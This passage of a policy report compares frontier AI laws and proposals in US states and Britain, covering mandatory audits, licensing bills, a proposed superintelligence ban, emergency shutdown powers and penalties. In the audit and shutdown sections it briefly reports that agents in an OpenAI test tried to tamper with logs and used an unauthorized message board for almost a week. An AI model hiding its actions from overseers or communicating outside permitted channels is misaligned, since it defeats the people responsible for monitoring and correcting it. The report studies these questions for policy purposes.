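None of the three state laws creates anything like this. Britain's clause comes closer because it would let the government inspect an AI company and test its systems after an incident, and AISI already employs people who could do the work. But OpenAI held the records of the July attack, and a British inspector seeking similar records would probably need the company's cooperation or help from the American authorities.

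## Independent audits

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires annual audits, in which an outsider examines a frontier developer's records whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### Testing, audit and certification

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scores above a set limit. There are four ways to check on it:

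- **Own evaluation:** the company runs the test itself.
- **Government testing:** a public body such as AISI runs a similar test.
- **Audit:** an outside firm goes through the company's records to see whether it ran the test, recorded the score accurately and respected its limit.
- **Certification:** a body with the authority to do so declares the model safe enough to use.

A company could pass the audit and release a dangerous model if it had set its limit far too high, while a company with a harmless model could fail because it skipped the test.

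| Check | Laws and proposals |
|---|---|
| Own evaluation | All three state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Government testing | AISI tests by agreement; Labour's unpublished short bill would have made testing compulsory |
| Audit | Illinois from 2028; S.B. 1047; early drafts of S.B. 53 and RAISE; Lord Holmes's bill |
| Certification | No enacted law |

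Some newer proposals would have outsiders judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, which goes beyond checking compliance. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that an independent evaluator examine a developer's models, review its latest risk report and say publicly whether it disagreed with the conclusions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes this proposal alongside an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He proposed something close to certification, with technical testing and auditing like that for aircraft and the power to block or reverse the release of models that fell short.

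### Illinois's annual audit

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, large frontier developers must "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028. For a company that becomes a large frontier developer later, the duty begins 90 days after it does so. For example, if a company's annual revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2029 and the duty would begin on 1 April. The text sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

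The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act on frameworks and disclosure. This includes whether the framework covers the ten required topics and whether the company follows it. The auditor also checks the company's transparency reports, its summaries of internal risks and its public statements. The audit does not directly cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other parts of the Act. However, the framework must explain how the company responds to incidents, and an auditor can check whether the company followed that procedure.

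Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". They must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The Act does not provide for any official to vet auditors.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer chooses the auditor and may choose a different one the following year.

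The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets and security, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the rules. The auditor must disclose its methods, the kind of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

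The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. Under the Act, public records laws do not apply to unredacted reports that officials hold, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

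A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident. An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty of its own and does not stop the developer from releasing models. But it may show that the developer broke its own framework, which is a separate violation, and the attorney general could base a lawsuit on it.

### Earlier audit clauses

Illinois's clause closely resembles one in S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, under binding rules set by a state agency. Illinois auditors mostly check whether developers keep promises they wrote themselves. Auditors under S.B. 1047 would have had a broader job, because the bill itself imposed safety duties, such as being able to shut a model down.

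New York's legislators dropped the annual audit from early drafts of the RAISE Act, probably in response to an objection that trade groups also made in California, that AI auditing had no settled standards and few qualified firms.

Audit clauses had repeatedly failed in California too. In July 2026, the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that no requirement for independent AI audits had become law in the state, and listed S.B. 53 and three other AI bills whose audit clauses had been removed. It concluded that legislators were interested in audits but had no framework for deciding who could carry them out, what standards auditors should apply and how to keep auditors independent.

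### California's verification and register laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that start to build a framework for third-party AI auditors but don't require any developer to be audited. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that he cited recent AI incidents and called on the federal government to pass national rules.

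S.B. 813 creates a category of specially recognized auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what expertise and independence they need, and how they can lose the title. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

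The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire an IVO to build or operate an AI system in California. It also states that the agency's published criteria are not a state endorsement of any model, so an IVO's approval is not state certification.

An audit gives a developer one modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could cite the audit as evidence that it took care, but a court could still find it liable. The injured person's lawyers might also ask to see the auditor's findings. An early version of the bill offered developers much more protection, since certification would have given them a defence against some injury claims.

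The other law, A.B. 1405, regulates the auditors. The agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only those on it may sell or carry out covered audits. These are audits that assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A firm checking whether a developer follows its S.B. 53 framework would probably need to register, but an outside laboratory that only tests whether a model can write malicious code probably would not.

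CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out stricter independence rules than Illinois has:

- Auditors may not judge systems or controls that they designed or operated for the company.
- Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit.
- A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the subject of the audit.
- Auditors must report any important gaps in the evidence or access they had.

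Legislators weakened one of these rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law bars them only during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

Auditors must describe their methods and qualifications, but the law does not require them to pass a test, so registration does not prove that they are competent. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after investigating.

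Virginia is the third state credited in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Its law, H.B. 797, only requires a legislative commission to study and recommend a way to license AI auditors, so Virginia is well behind the other two states. The coalition, which campaigned for the California laws, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

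### Accredited auditors and AISI in Britain

Lord Holmes proposed official approval of AI auditors in November 2023, nearly three years before California's laws. Under the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, an AI Authority would have accredited independent auditors. Ministers would have had to make regulations requiring any business that developed, deployed or used AI to let those auditors examine its "processes and systems".

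Accreditation could have ensured auditors' competence better than California's register if the Authority had set a demanding test. But the bill did not say how often audits should happen, what standard auditors should apply or whether anyone would publish the results. Ministers would also have needed to decide which of the many businesses the bill covered were worth auditing.

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims as one of Britain's gaps. Verifying those claims could take more than an audit. An auditor can check the records if a company says it tested a model for cyber skills, but someone has to test the model to check a claim that it cannot break into a hospital network.

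AISI can already do the testing when a developer cooperates. To carry out audits, it would also need a legal right to see internal records and question staff, and people who know how to trace decisions through a company. It would need a standard to audit against, and because Britain does not require developers to have a safety framework, the closest available is the set of commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. AISI would also have to issue formal findings, and another body would need the power to act on them.

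AISI's current work could also compromise its independence as an auditor. It tells developers about weaknesses so they can fix them, and if it later audited those fixes, it would partly be judging its own advice. California bars auditors from judging controls they helped design. AISI would also need outside scrutiny because one of the incidents Narayan described in September was its own. A separate regulator could avoid much of this by hiring or accrediting auditors and leaving AISI to test models and advise on technical standards.

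### The case for compulsory audits

Supporters compare AI audits with financial ones. At a hearing on A.B. 1405, the Transparency Coalition's chief executive said that businesses "would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. The comparison holds only if there are enough competent auditors, they have standards to audit against and access to the information they need, and payment from developers does not influence their findings.

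#### Standards to audit against

In a letter opposing California's A.B. 1405, CalChamber, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Legislators partly conceded the point in the bill, which requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

The Transparency Coalition says the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, released in 2023. That slightly understates what exists, because companies can already get certified against ISO 42001, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for managing AI. But neither document specifies how reliably a frontier model must refuse to help someone make a nerve agent.

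An audit like Illinois's can partly avoid this problem, because the developer's own framework supplies much of the standard. If a company promised to finish certain tests before each release, an auditor can compare the test and release dates. Vague promises are harder to audit. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, two competent auditors might have disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required. But unlike the watchdog group that complained, an auditor could have read internal documents showing how OpenAI's staff understood the wording before the release.

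Waiting for complete standards would also delay learning what they should say. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to learn this was to try out a testing regime and gather evidence. Illinois gave companies and auditors almost 18 months to prepare, which is reasonable for checking specific promises. California's criteria for IVOs are due the same day Illinois's duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors will probably have to plan without them.

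#### Enough competent auditors

CalChamber's representative said at the A.B. 1405 hearing that a register was "premature" and would lead to audits of inconsistent or questionable quality. But the law covers so few companies that perhaps a dozen good teams could do all the audits at first.

Finding the right people for those teams will be harder. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's July incident examined one episode, whereas an auditor has to examine ten topics and every frontier model the company has. Illinois allows an accounting firm to supply the auditing skills and hire AI specialists, but a firm that hired too few might check that each document existed without understanding it.

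Compulsory audits could increase the supply of AI auditors, because firms have little reason to train them without customers. Anthropic also proposes government funding for new evaluators. But stricter independence rules will sometimes exclude the best-qualified people. An engineer who ran safety tests at OpenAI until March could not audit those tests in October under California's rules, even though few people would understand them better.

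#### Payment and independence

The weakest part of the Illinois law is that an auditor that writes a critical report can lose next year's contract, though not its fee for that report.

The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors protect their reputations, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's fraudulent accounts. The case also supports the opposite conclusion, since the threat to its reputation did not stop Andersen, which was earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. In 2002, Congress responded by restricting what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect auditors' work. Illinois has no such inspections, and it is unclear whether its ban on a "financial interest" covers a large consulting contract.

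Good experimental evidence shows that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, Esther Duflo and other economists instead assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. Auditing AI safety requires more judgment than measuring pollution, which probably gives a paying client more room to influence the result.

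Legislators could cheaply reduce much of auditors' dependence on the developers they audit. Anthropic suggested pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its frontier AI law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. But few firms are qualified, so the state might sometimes have only one or two to choose from.

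#### Seeing what matters

A competent, independent auditor can still miss a serious problem if the company controls what the auditor sees. Illinois gives access to "materials" but does not mention interviewing staff or running the model. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would have given auditors access to personnel as well as records and required audits twice a year. Anthropic's proposal included access to the developer's most capable models.

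In OpenAI's July incident, the agents tried to tamper with logs, so an auditor who relied on the company's records might have had an incomplete account. An annual audit could also have come many months later, after the company had replaced the model.

Developers have good reasons to limit access, since an auditor's laptop could leak model weights or instructions for a weapon. Making auditors work on the premises is a sensible precaution. Restricting auditors' notes is more troublesome, because they need evidence to defend a finding that the company disputes. It could also conflict with California's A.B. 1405, which requires registered auditors to keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years. A firm that audited the same framework for both states might be unable to follow the developer's restrictions and also comply with California law.

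The audit can be useful even if it misses some things, because employees may be less likely to skip a test if they know someone will ask for the results. Illinois also requires auditors to describe the information they reviewed, so readers can see whether the auditors talked to engineers or only read policies.

### A weak framework, perfectly followed

A developer could commit in its framework to running one cybersecurity test on every new model and having senior staff "consider" the result before release. If the test found that its latest model could break into hospital networks, senior staff could consider the result in a ten-minute meeting, release the model and still comply with the framework.

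Although the auditor understands the test, sees every document and comes under no pressure from the company, it has to report that the developer substantially complied, because the Act does not require it to judge whether the company's limits are strict enough. The auditor could object if the framework left out one of the ten topics, and its assessment of internal controls might mention the ten-minute meeting.

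A rival that had made 50 specific promises might withhold a similar model but finish several other tests late. Its auditor could report material deviations, and a hospital choosing between the two companies might trust the wrong one.

Asking auditors to judge the framework itself would solve this. Obernolte introduced a bill to do so, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, under the bill, licensed IVOs would continually assess whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. California considered something similar. The June version of S.B. 813 would have created a commission to write "advanced safety standards" that went beyond legal compliance, but the final law has neither the commission nor those standards.

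The trade groups' complaint about missing standards is much stronger against audits that judge whether a framework is adequate than against those that check whether, for example, a meeting took place. To judge adequacy, an auditor has to decide how much risk of an attack on a hospital the public should accept, and a private firm has no obvious right to decide that. The Commons business committee said that an accountable government should define acceptable risk, which would give auditors a limit to apply.

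Until a government does that, legislators could make audits harder to misread. They could require every report to state prominently that the auditor did not assess whether the developer's limits were safe, and to list each commitment that leaves the final decision to the developer. The developer in the example would still pass, but readers would learn that it had never promised to withhold a dangerous model.

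## Licences, bans and powers to stop a model

An auditor in Illinois may find that a developer ignored its own limits on dangerous models, but that finding won't keep a model off the market. No US state had enacted a licence for frontier models by October 2026, and ministers in Britain have no general power to block one. Legislators in the two countries have considered five other ways to control what developers build and release:

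- Under a licence, a developer may not release a model, or sometimes even train it, until an official agrees.
- Under registration, the developer notifies the authorities and can then go ahead.
- A conditional ban forbids a release that creates an unreasonable risk, but the developer decides for itself whether the risk is unreasonable.
- An outright ban forbids a whole class of system, however careful its developer is.
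- A stop power lets an official order a developer to pause training, withhold a model or withdraw it. Until the official acts, the developer can proceed.

The choice between licences, bans and powers to stop a model matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because each measure places the burden of proof differently. For example, a company might test a new model, and experts might be evenly split on whether it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

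| Measure | Who has to show what | Likely result if experts are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer must persuade an official that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased |
| Registration | Nobody has to show anything about safety | The developer can release it |
| Conditional ban | The state must prove, usually afterwards, that the risk was unreasonable | The developer decides, and the state would struggle to win in court |
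| Outright ban | The state must prove that the system belongs to the banned class | The developer can release it unless it belongs to that class |
| Stop power | The official must have the grounds the law requires, such as a reasonable belief that the model is dangerous | The developer can release it unless the official acts |

Evidence about frontier models is often this unclear, as it was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

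### New York's licensing bill

In October 2023, New York State Assembly Member Clyde Vanel introduced A8195, the *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2023). It would have required a licence from New York's secretary of state to operate a "high-risk" AI system.

The bill had no computation threshold. Its list of high-risk systems included software for medical diagnosis, credit scoring and targeted advertising, and anything whose capabilities could cause significant financial or emotional harm. A frontier model would almost certainly have needed a licence, but so would a small bank's program for assessing loans.

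Developers of autonomous weapons would have needed a licence before starting work, but other developers could have built a system first and applied for one before putting it to use. The bill's "duty to register" meant applying for this licence, so a developer could not have just notified the state and proceeded.

The bill's test for refusing a licence was poorly suited to AI because it assessed the applicant, not the model. The secretary could refuse a licence only after finding that the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not command the community's confidence. New York applies similar wording to businesses that cash checks, where the main worry is a dishonest owner. But an honest company with experienced staff can still build a model that helps someone make a weapon. Another part of the bill would have banned some AI systems outright, and officials could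 have written further rules. The licensing test also moved some of the burden of proof back to the state, because the secretary had to make a finding against the applicant.

A licensed company would have needed written consent to upgrade its system. The secretary would have had 30 business days to answer and could have extended that once by the same length. Without an answer by the deadline, the upgrade would have been approved. For a rewrite that amounted to a new version, the review could have taken 180 business days plus an extension of up to 180 days, or about 14 months. If the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can finish kept doubling every five months, it would grow about sevenfold in that time.

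These rules applied to changes in source code, but developers improve frontier models mainly by adjusting their weights. Read literally, the bill would have let a company retrain an approved model into a much more dangerous one without seeking permission, as long as it did not change the source code.

The bill would also have let the secretary suspend a licence for up to 30 days, without notice or a hearing, if there was a substantial risk of public harm or of a system becoming "uncontained". A system was uncontained if so many people had copied critical parts of its code that nobody could realistically control its use. An employee who deliberately let that happen without permission would have committed a felony.

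LegiScan's *Comments* page lists A8195 as dead and gives its last action as a referral to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2024. Vanel and two colleagues introduced a successor, A3356, in January 2025, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025). The new bill went to the same committee, and Legilist's *A 3356* records no action after 7 January 2026. It will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it.

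### Release bans and shutdown duties

S.B. 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both contained a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could use such a model internally only for training, testing and complying with the law.

The ban in RAISE would have been difficult to enforce, because the attorney general would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, perhaps before the model had hurt anyone and while the company held most of the evidence. But it would still have given companies a reason to take internal warnings seriously. If an engineer had written that a model was too dangerous to release, the attorney general could have used the message in court. Governor Hochul's negotiators removed the ban, so a New York developer now has to withhold a dangerous model only if its own safety framework commits it to doing so.

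S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would also have required developers, before they began training a large model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under their control. Scott Wiener narrowed the duty to exclude copies that other people had downloaded, after open-source developers complained that they could not recall published files. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers.

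Under the shutdown duty, the developer had to describe in its safety plan when it would shut a model down. The duty was not itself a power to stop a model, and the attorney general would have needed a court order to force a shutdown. But the duty would have made such a power much more useful, since an order to halt a model achieves little if the company has no quick way to obey.

The duty would also have covered OpenAI's agents in July 2026, whereas the release ban exempted testing. It might not have changed much, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped its own test at any time. The agents still used an unauthorized message board for almost a week, and being able to stop a model helps only if the company notices that something is wrong.

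The states kept a requirement closer to registration. Large developers will have to file an ownership statement in New York and Illinois. The statement covers the company, not each model, and neither state can reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

### The British bill to ban superintelligence

In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer urged the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international agreement to prohibit it. Alex Sobel introduced a bill with similar aims in the Commons on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule. ControlAI had drafted the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

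The draft that ControlAI published would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would order the model's weights to be forfeited and normally destroyed.

The draft would criminalize much more than creating a system that could overpower the British state. It also counts deliberately improving one of the "precursor skills", such as autonomous hacking, as facilitating superintelligence. On a literal reading, a start-up that trained a model to break into hospital networks to find their weaknesses would commit the main offence. Under the draft, intending to produce benefits is no defence.

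The bill would also ban automated AI research, where AI systems do a substantial part of the work of developing AI and a person does not approve each main stage in advance. If a London laboratory let agents choose and run the experiments for its next model, its directors could face life imprisonment even if the model was nowhere near superintelligent. The bill could therefore stop more current work than its name suggests. One reason to draw the line this early is that it would be too late to prosecute someone after they had built a system able to defeat the army.

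Recklessness would be easier to prove if someone's work had materially improved one of the precursor skills, because the court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping others to develop it. Ignoring the precautions ministers had prescribed could then be enough to establish recklessness, unless the defendant had evidence to the contrary.

Besides the ban, the draft contains two stop powers for the home secretary:

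- A suspension notice could halt an activity if the home secretary reasonably believed that someone had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing might contribute to superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum period.
- An emergency direction could halt or restrict a system even if its developer had broken no law. The home secretary would need a reasonable belief that a precursor skill was approaching a level that threatened national security. Each direction could last up to six months, and renewing it would require a statement to Parliament.

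For frontier models, the emergency direction is probably the most useful part of the draft, because ministers could use it without proving that anyone had built, or was trying to build, superintelligence.

#### The letter and the second reading

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to back the bill and seek an international agreement through the G20. The bill would ban a technology that does not yet exist. Stan reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others.

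Sobel has also joined a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a security threat and support binding rules for the most powerful AI. He argues that the danger of AI that nobody can control grows the longer Britain delays international talks. The government had already declined to support his bill, and the letter did not change its position.

The Commons listed the bill for second reading on Friday 13 November. A listing does not guarantee a debate, and a single MP can call out "object" to block a bill that the House has not reached. Davies described Ben Lake's debate on 19 November as the first of its kind in the Commons chamber, which is some evidence that MPs did not debate Sobel's bill six days earlier. The bill had not become law by early December.

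### Emergency shutdown powers

Sobel had earlier tried to add a narrower power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru.

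A minister could have used the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this had created a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials had closed premises or turned off systems to enforce the rules, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

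The amendment would also have required data center operators to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line open to ministers and hold regular exercises. MPs sent the bill to the Lords in June without the amendment.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea there. He called his proposed powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Another of his amendments refers to a proposed clause that would give AISI powers of inspection and enforcement (House of Lords, 2026, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*).

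The government rejected the shutdown power on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). According to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026), its main argument was that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, had some sympathy with the government. He thought one country's switch could not work without the cooperation of AI providers and infrastructure companies, according to the Slovenian report *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (Monitor, 2026).

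The government's argument is sound for an attack launched from foreign servers, but Clement-Jones had proposed a last resort, not a complete defense. If agents running in a data center near London were attacking British hospitals, ministers would want to be able to turn them off, even if other copies existed in Virginia.

Clement-Jones's amendment does not appear to have succeeded. The Lords held the bill's committee stage in Grand Committee, where a single objection can defeat an amendment. In November, the Commons business committee still listed the lack of a power to halt deployment among Britain's gaps.

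#### A stop power aimed at customers

Amendments tabled in the House of Lords by the minister Baroness Lloyd would let the government order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's product if it posed a risk to national security. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could cover products from suppliers anywhere in the world.

The amendments cover software and online services without singling out AI, so ministers could apparently order a hospital trust or power company to remove a dangerous model. Ministers already have a similar power over telecoms companies, which they used to order the removal of equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. Such an order would not stop the model or affect ordinary customers. The proposal is based on the assumption that keeping a dangerous product out of essential services is worthwhile, which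 is in tension with the government's claim that blocking a model in the UK would do little.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a broader power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, which could mean delaying or prohibiting a release, or withdrawing a model already on sale. The committee also wants developers to produce evidence of safety before release. Together, these changes would come close to a licence, because an official would see the evidence and could block the release. But unless the law made developers wait for a decision, a model would still go on sale if the official missed the danger or ran out of time.

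### The argument for licensing

#### Harms that nobody can undo

Supporters of licensing argue that some harms cannot be undone. A fine does not help the victims of a pandemic, and the company that caused it could not pay for the damage. For the same reason, governments require approval for medicines and nuclear reactors before anyone uses them.

However, a developer can correct many mistakes with a hosted model because it runs on computers the developer controls. The developer can block a type of request, restrict the model to certain customers or withdraw it within hours. The irreversibility argument therefore does not justify a licence for every new chatbot, though it is much stronger for open-weight models and for abilities so dangerous that a few hours of access could be enough to cause lasting harm.

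#### Developers' judgment of their own risks

The next claim is that developers misjudge the danger. OpenAI presumably believed its test environment would contain its agents, and it was wrong. Companies also have a financial reason to be optimistic, because they receive the profits from a release but bear only part of the harm from any catastrophe.

A licence is valuable mostly because it controls the least careful company. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 although no law required it to, but one developer's good judgment doesn't prevent a less careful rival's mistakes.

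#### Whether a regulator would judge better

Licensing also requires a regulator that makes better decisions than developers do. A regulator can do this without knowing more about a model than the engineers who built it, as long as it can see their evidence and has no financial interest in the release. AISI's record suggests that a public body can employ people capable of this work.

Licensing is difficult because current tests are weak, and a licence requirement would not improve them. It would only determine what happens when the tests leave doubt. A strict regulator might then refuse almost every advanced model, which would amount to a ban, while a lenient one would give government approval to models it did not understand.

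Officials also have reasons to be too cautious. The public will blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits they lose when an official delays a safe one.

#### Delay and established companies

Licensing delays can also cause harm. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them, and hackers can use a foreign model while defenders wait for a British or Californian permit to be granted. New York's bill tried to reduce delays for ordinary upgrades by treating an upgrade as approved if the office did not respond in time, but an overworked office could then approve a dangerous upgrade by default. Legislators could apply that rule only to low-risk changes and require an explicit decision on models with dangerous abilities.

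Licences can also protect the companies that already have them from competition. OpenAI argued for licensing in 2023, when it was ahead of most of its rivals and could easily afford to comply. New York's bill would have given the AI industry four of the sixteen seats on a council advising on licences, and reserved none for independent scientists. Council members could not have decided applications, but they could have commented on a competitor's. A high computation threshold would exempt most small companies from licensing, but not a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

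#### Open weights and development abroad

Open-weight models are the best argument for a licence, because nobody can recall the files after publication. They also show its limits most clearly, because a developer in China could publish the files without asking a British or American official. New York's bill tried to deal with this by treating the platform hosting publicly available code as the code's operator. A site such as Hugging Face might then have needed permission for every high-risk system it hosted, or might have blocked users in New York instead.

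*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported a related objection, that stopping development in Britain would not protect the country from systems built in the US. This is a serious objection to Sobel's ban. In response, ControlAI's draft requires ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition. The objection is weaker against a licence to offer a model in Britain, because a company that trained its model in Texas would still need the licence.

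The case for licensing is therefore strongest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a very capable model. For hosted models, legislators could get much of the benefit by requiring developers to submit evidence before release and giving a regulator the power to intervene quickly. The regulator might not spot a danger in time, but developers would not have to wait for officials to approve every model.

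### Three hard cases

| Measure | Model already copied worldwide | Model used only internally | Foreign model offered in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Too late, except to punish whoever published it | Works if the law covers training or internal use | Works if the developer wants British customers |
| Registration | May identify the original developer | Tells officials that the model exists, if the law covers it | Gives officials someone to contact |
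| Conditional ban | Can punish the release but not reverse it | Depends on the exceptions for training and testing | Works if a British court can enforce it |
| Outright ban | Can outlaw use but not find every copy | Works if the law covers development | Does little about development abroad |
| Stop power | Can shut down some copies in Britain | Works if officials know about the model | Can stop British customers from using it |

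#### A model already copied worldwide

A copied model is harder for a government to stop if it is small, because a small model can run on a laptop, whereas the largest need several expensive chips that are mostly in data centers. Sobel's amendment could have let the government shut down copies in British data centers during an emergency, provided they were available to many people in Britain or to essential services. An attacker could move a copy to a foreign data center, but would lose some time. New York's bill relied on deterrence by making it a crime to let a system spread beyond control without permission.

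#### A dangerous model used only internally

Suppose a laboratory in London has an unreleased model that is very good at hacking and uses it to help develop the next one. A British law like New York's licensing bill would probably require a licence once the laboratory was using the model for real work, but not while engineers were still building or testing it. The conditional bans in S.B. 1047 and the first RAISE Act had a comparable gap, and the laboratory could argue that helping to develop another model counted as training.

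Sobel's amendment would not apply, because the laboratory had not made the model available to the public or to essential services. ControlAI's draft would cover the model in several ways, including through an emergency direction to stop using it. But the home secretary would first have to know that the model existed. Britain does not require developers to report their internal models, so ministers might depend on a whistleblower or on the laboratory choosing to tell AISI.

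#### A foreign model offered in Britain

If a company trains a model in Texas and sells access to British hospitals, ControlAI's draft would not make the training a crime, because it excludes activities carried out wholly abroad. A hospital could commit an offence by knowingly operating a superintelligent system, but almost no model on sale today would meet that definition. Sobel's amendment covered data centers regulated in Britain, so it would not have let ministers turn off the servers in Texas.

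The government's proposed power to give orders to customers would work better here. Once regulations covered the hospitals, ministers could tell them to stop using the model without the developer's cooperation. The developer could still sell it to everyone else in Britain. The order could also harm patients if doctors relied on the model and had no replacement, so hospitals would need a backup before ministers could safely use the power.

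## Enforcement, federal pre-emption and reach over foreign developers

The three state laws apply to some of the richest companies in the world, so their effect depends on who can sue those companies and what a court can order. In all three states, the attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcement, and Congress could take that power away. No one can override the UK Parliament in this way, but most of the companies it would regulate keep their models, records and engineers abroad.

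### Penalties and private lawsuits

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Private lawsuits for breaking the frontier law | No express bar | Barred | Barred |
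| Whistleblower lawsuits under the frontier law | Yes | No | No |

Under California's penalty section, which Counsel Stack (2026) reproduces, large developers can be liable for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned false statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow their own framework. The size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

Even the maximum is tiny for a leading company. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. The quarter had 92 days, so:

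$17 billion ÷ (92 × 24 × 60 minutes) ≈ $128,000 a minute

$1 million ÷ $128,000 a minute ≈ 8 minutes

Anthropic would earn $3 million, the maximum penalty for a repeat violation, in about 23 minutes. A company that only just qualifies as a large developer, with revenue of $500 million a year, would need more than 17 hours to earn $1 million. By contrast, Britain's cyber security bill would cap penalties at 4% of worldwide turnover, or about $2.7 billion for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter.

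State penalties can accumulate because the maximum applies to each violation. Nolan reported that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. But California's penalty section does not explain how to count violations. If a company releases a model without a required safeguard and leaves it on sale for 100 days, a court would have to decide whether the company broke the law once or 100 times.

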